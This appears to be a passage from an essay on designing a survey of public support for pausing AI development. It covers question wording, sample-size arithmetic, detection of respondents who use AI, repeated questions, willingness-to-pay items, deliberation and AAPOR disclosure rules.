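Half of each group would also read arguments for and against a pause. An organization campaigning for a pause and one opposing it would each write its best case in the same number of words, and each could challenge factual errors in the other's. Both should approve the list of policies as well as the arguments. If they can't agree on a sentence, the pollster can randomly assign respondents to one version or the other and report the difference in results.

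General questions about AI should come in an earlier survey. In the seven-country experiment *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents said whether AI was a risk and whether it needed regulation before they compared any proposals. Answering those questions first may have made them think about danger.

### How many people the study needs

To compare two wordings, a pollster must decide how small a difference is worth detecting. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support, the number of people needed for each wording is

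*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell 60% from 55%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530.

Weighting increases the number of respondents needed. YouGov's 2026 margin of error was 3.8 points, compared with 3.0 under the simple formula, so a survey weighted as heavily would need (3.8 ÷ 3.0)² ≈ 1.6 times as many people to be as precise as an unweighted one.

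| Levels of support to tell apart | People per wording | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 620 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 2,450 |
| 61% and 58% | 4,200 | 6,700 |
| 61% and 60% | 37,500 | 60,000 |

A poll that gives each of three forms to 2,450 people needs 7,350 respondents. YouGov's 2023 experiment had about 333 people per wording, too few to reliably detect even a 10-point difference.

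The pollster should choose one main comparison in advance. Testing all three pairs of forms raises the risk that at least one difference will appear by chance. Keeping that risk at 5% would take about 2,040 people per form before weighting, instead of 1,530.

The other random assignments need no extra people. Half the sample, about 3,675 people, would read that other countries had joined the pause, and the other half would read that they hadn't. That is enough to detect a difference of about 4 points after weighting. But finding out whether foreign participation matters more in one form than another would take a much larger study.

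### Who answers, and whether they are people

The respondents should come from a probability panel, since weighting can't fully correct the bias in an opt-in sample. Random recruitment also keeps out most automated respondents, but panel members can still ask a chatbot for answers.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested ways of detecting respondents' use of AI and found existing quality checks largely inadequate. It recommends telling people whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, recording keystrokes and adding open-ended attention checks. Stricter controls aren't always better, since blocking copy and paste lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

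Jenke and King advise against removing people who fail attention checks. Pass rates for six common checks ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%, so the choice of check largely determines who stays in the sample. They prefer to ask respondents how preoccupied they were with worries just before the survey. About a third of respondents were very or fairly preoccupied, and the very preoccupied were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer than those who were not preoccupied at all.

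Removing preoccupied people would suit a laboratory experiment better than a measure of what the public wants. Younger respondents were more often preoccupied, and a worried parent's vote counts as much as anyone else's. The pollster should keep preoccupied people in the main sample and publish the results with and without them.

### Asking again

Jenke and King found that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when they were asked the same two-option question again a few minutes later. People who spent about two seconds on the question were no more consistent than if they had answered at random. Those who spent ten seconds or more still changed their answer about 22% of the time.

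The pause study should therefore repeat its key question near the end of the first interview, after enough other questions that people are unlikely to remember their first answer. About 1,500 respondents would answer it twice more in a second interview a month later. Changes within an interview measure noise, since nothing has happened in between. If 23% of people change their answer within an interview but 33% change it between interviews, the difference suggests that some people have changed their minds or that the effect of the first questionnaire has faded.

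Repeating questions may also help to detect AI respondents. When Jenke and King had a language model imitate 1,500 of their respondents, its answers were much more consistent than people's. An unusually consistent group of respondents would therefore be worth checking, though someone could program an AI agent to answer inconsistently.

### How much people care

A reliable measure needs separate questions about how important a pause is to people, because someone can hold a steady view on it and never act on it. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, cites research that found only a small and unreliable link between how important people consider an issue and how stable their opinions on it are. Political scientists had expected a stronger link, but the later research covered more surveys.

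To measure how much people care about AI policy, it's better to have them rank AI against issues such as health care and immigration than to ask "How important is AI policy to you?", because a person can call every issue very important. It also helps to ask whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked because of that candidate's position on pausing AI.

Pollsters could also attach a price to a pause. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on surveys that ask what people would pay to protect nature. It recommended asking how people would vote on a measure with a stated cost, and letting them say that they would not vote. A pollster could ask three randomly assigned groups to suppose that a pause would cost their household $50, $200 or $600 a year respectively, because nobody knows the real figure.

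If support is the same at all three prices, people probably aren't weighing the cost. William Desvousges and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked what people would pay to save migrating birds from oil ponds. The average was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The pause study could test the pause's length in the same way. If people would pay no more for a two-year pause than for a six-month one, their answers show approval of pausing in general rather than a judgment about a specific pause.

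### A group that deliberates

Existing deliberations on AI haven't had participants judge a pause, and in the 2023 forum, invited participants were less likely than the control group to complete the process. A better design would have everyone commit to a weekend of discussion before learning the topic. The organisers would then randomly assign people to discuss either AI policy or an unrelated subject, such as housing, for the same pay. Both groups would answer the two model questions before the weekend, immediately afterwards and three months later.

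According to the sample-size table, telling 60% from 50% takes 385 people per group. Knowing people's earlier answers reduces that number. If 60% support a pause and 23% change their answer between interviews, the correlation between the two answers is

1 − 0.23 ÷ (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.52,

and the study needs 385 × (1 − 0.52²) ≈ 280 people per group. But people who discuss AI together influence each other, so ten members of one group provide less information than ten separate people. If that similarity amounts to a correlation of 0.05, the organisers need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many participants, or about 400.

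### What the pollster should publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its rules for members in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires pollsters to publish the exact wording of a question and any earlier material likely to influence the answers. They must also name the sponsor, say whether the sample was random and describe their checks for bots and fabricated profiles. Other details, such as how the panel was recruited and how many people were in each subgroup, must be provided within 30 days of a request.

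The code also limits the use of margins of error. A pollster with an opt-in sample may report one only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it and how the model's assumptions were checked. The AI Policy Institute reported a margin of 4.2 points for its opt-in survey in June 2026 and described its weighting, but its report doesn't include such an account. An AAPOR member would have to add that account or leave out the margin.

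Disclosure makes a poll easier to check, but a pollster could meet every disclosure rule and still ask a leading question without realising it. AAPOR's code requires members to take due care over questionnaires and forbids them from choosing methods they know will mislead, but the code itself doesn't give detailed advice on design. It also doesn't require them to publish an analysis plan in advance. The pause study needs one, because its three forms and several random assignments would give a campaigner many percentages to choose from.

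Jenke and King skipped such a plan, arguing that online surveys are now cheap enough to test each idea again on new people. Retesting suits research on how people answer questions, but it works less well for measuring opinion on AI. That opinion may change between surveys, so a different result the next month wouldn't show that the original was wrong.

### Cheaper versions

At illustrative prices of $40 per interview on a probability panel and $4 on an opt-in panel, the main survey would cost $294,000, not counting the repeat interviews and the deliberation.

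A cheaper plan, at less than a quarter of the price, would run the wording experiment on an opt-in panel for about $29,000 and put the best version of each question to 1,000 people on a probability panel for $40,000. Random assignment makes the comparison between wordings fair among the people who took part, even if they are unusual, while the probability sample gives a better estimate of overall support. The plan would fail if wording affected opt-in respondents differently from everyone else. Bogus respondents would also make the effects of wording look smaller. If 10% of the sample answered the same way whatever the wording, a 5-point effect would look like 4.5 points, and detecting it would take about 23% more people.

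If even that is too expensive, the pollster should keep the full description of the pause, the safety-standards option and the repeated question, and drop the deliberation and the prices. Repeating one question adds less than a minute to an interview.

Replacing human respondents with AI would save more money but would not reliably measure public preferences. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated respondents with a real survey of media use in South Korea. The simulation was off by about 17 percentage points on average with the questions in a fixed order, and by about 15 in random order. Errors that large would hide most of the wording effects that the pause study is meant to measure. Under AAPOR's code, pollsters should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey".

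AI could help more with deliberation. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents interview people and then discuss AI policy on their behalf. In an experiment with 746 people, participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. In simulations, agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in AI policy, but they recommend using agents to supplement human input, not replace it.

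### Whether there is a preference to measure

The most serious objection to this design is that people may have no preference to measure. If they have never thought about pausing AI, all three forms of the question may just prompt them to make up an answer.

Jenke and King think that unstable answers are weak evidence that people lack views. They told people that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them than Candidate B, and asked them to vote in four races. The best strategy was to choose A every time, yet 45% divided their votes, so people can answer inconsistently even when they know which option is probably better for them. But their argument is about major issues, and they accept that everyone lacks views on some subjects, which for many people may include a pause in AI development.

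Repeated answers can help distinguish people who sometimes misreport their preference from people who have none. Suppose that 60% support a pause and 23% change their answer when asked again. Perhaps everyone has a preference but gives the wrong answer about 13% of the time, in which case true support is about 64%. Or perhaps 46% of people have no view and choose either answer with equal probability, while 37% firmly support a pause and 17% firmly oppose it. Both explanations would produce the same results from two answers. With four answers, about 8% of people should split evenly between support and opposition if everyone has a preference, compared with about 17% if 46% are guessing. The study therefore asks twice in each of two interviews, although real changes of mind during the month would blur the comparison.

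Clayton and colleagues' correction for random error in conjoint experiments relies on the first explanation. A pollster who applied the same reasoning here without checking it could report 64% support when only 37% had a settled view in favour.

Consistent answers don't prove that people have thought about an issue either. In two sets of repeated surveys with more than 22,000 people, Dias found that people mainly kept opinions that matched their party's position, even if those opinions conflicted with their own values. If the parties take clear sides on a pause, answers may become more stable just because people have learned what their party thinks.

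A legislator can still use opinions that people form during an interview, since many voters also make up their minds about a ballot measure shortly before they vote. Their usefulness depends on whether majority support holds when the form of the question changes, after respondents hear arguments from both sides, and after a month's delay. If support stays near 60% throughout, the legislator can expect a similar response to a similar proposal. If it ranges from 35% to 65%, the pollster should publish each figure with the conditions that produced it. Even a steady 60% may include many people who are guessing, because their changes of answer cancel out, so the pollster should also report how many people gave the same answer all four times.
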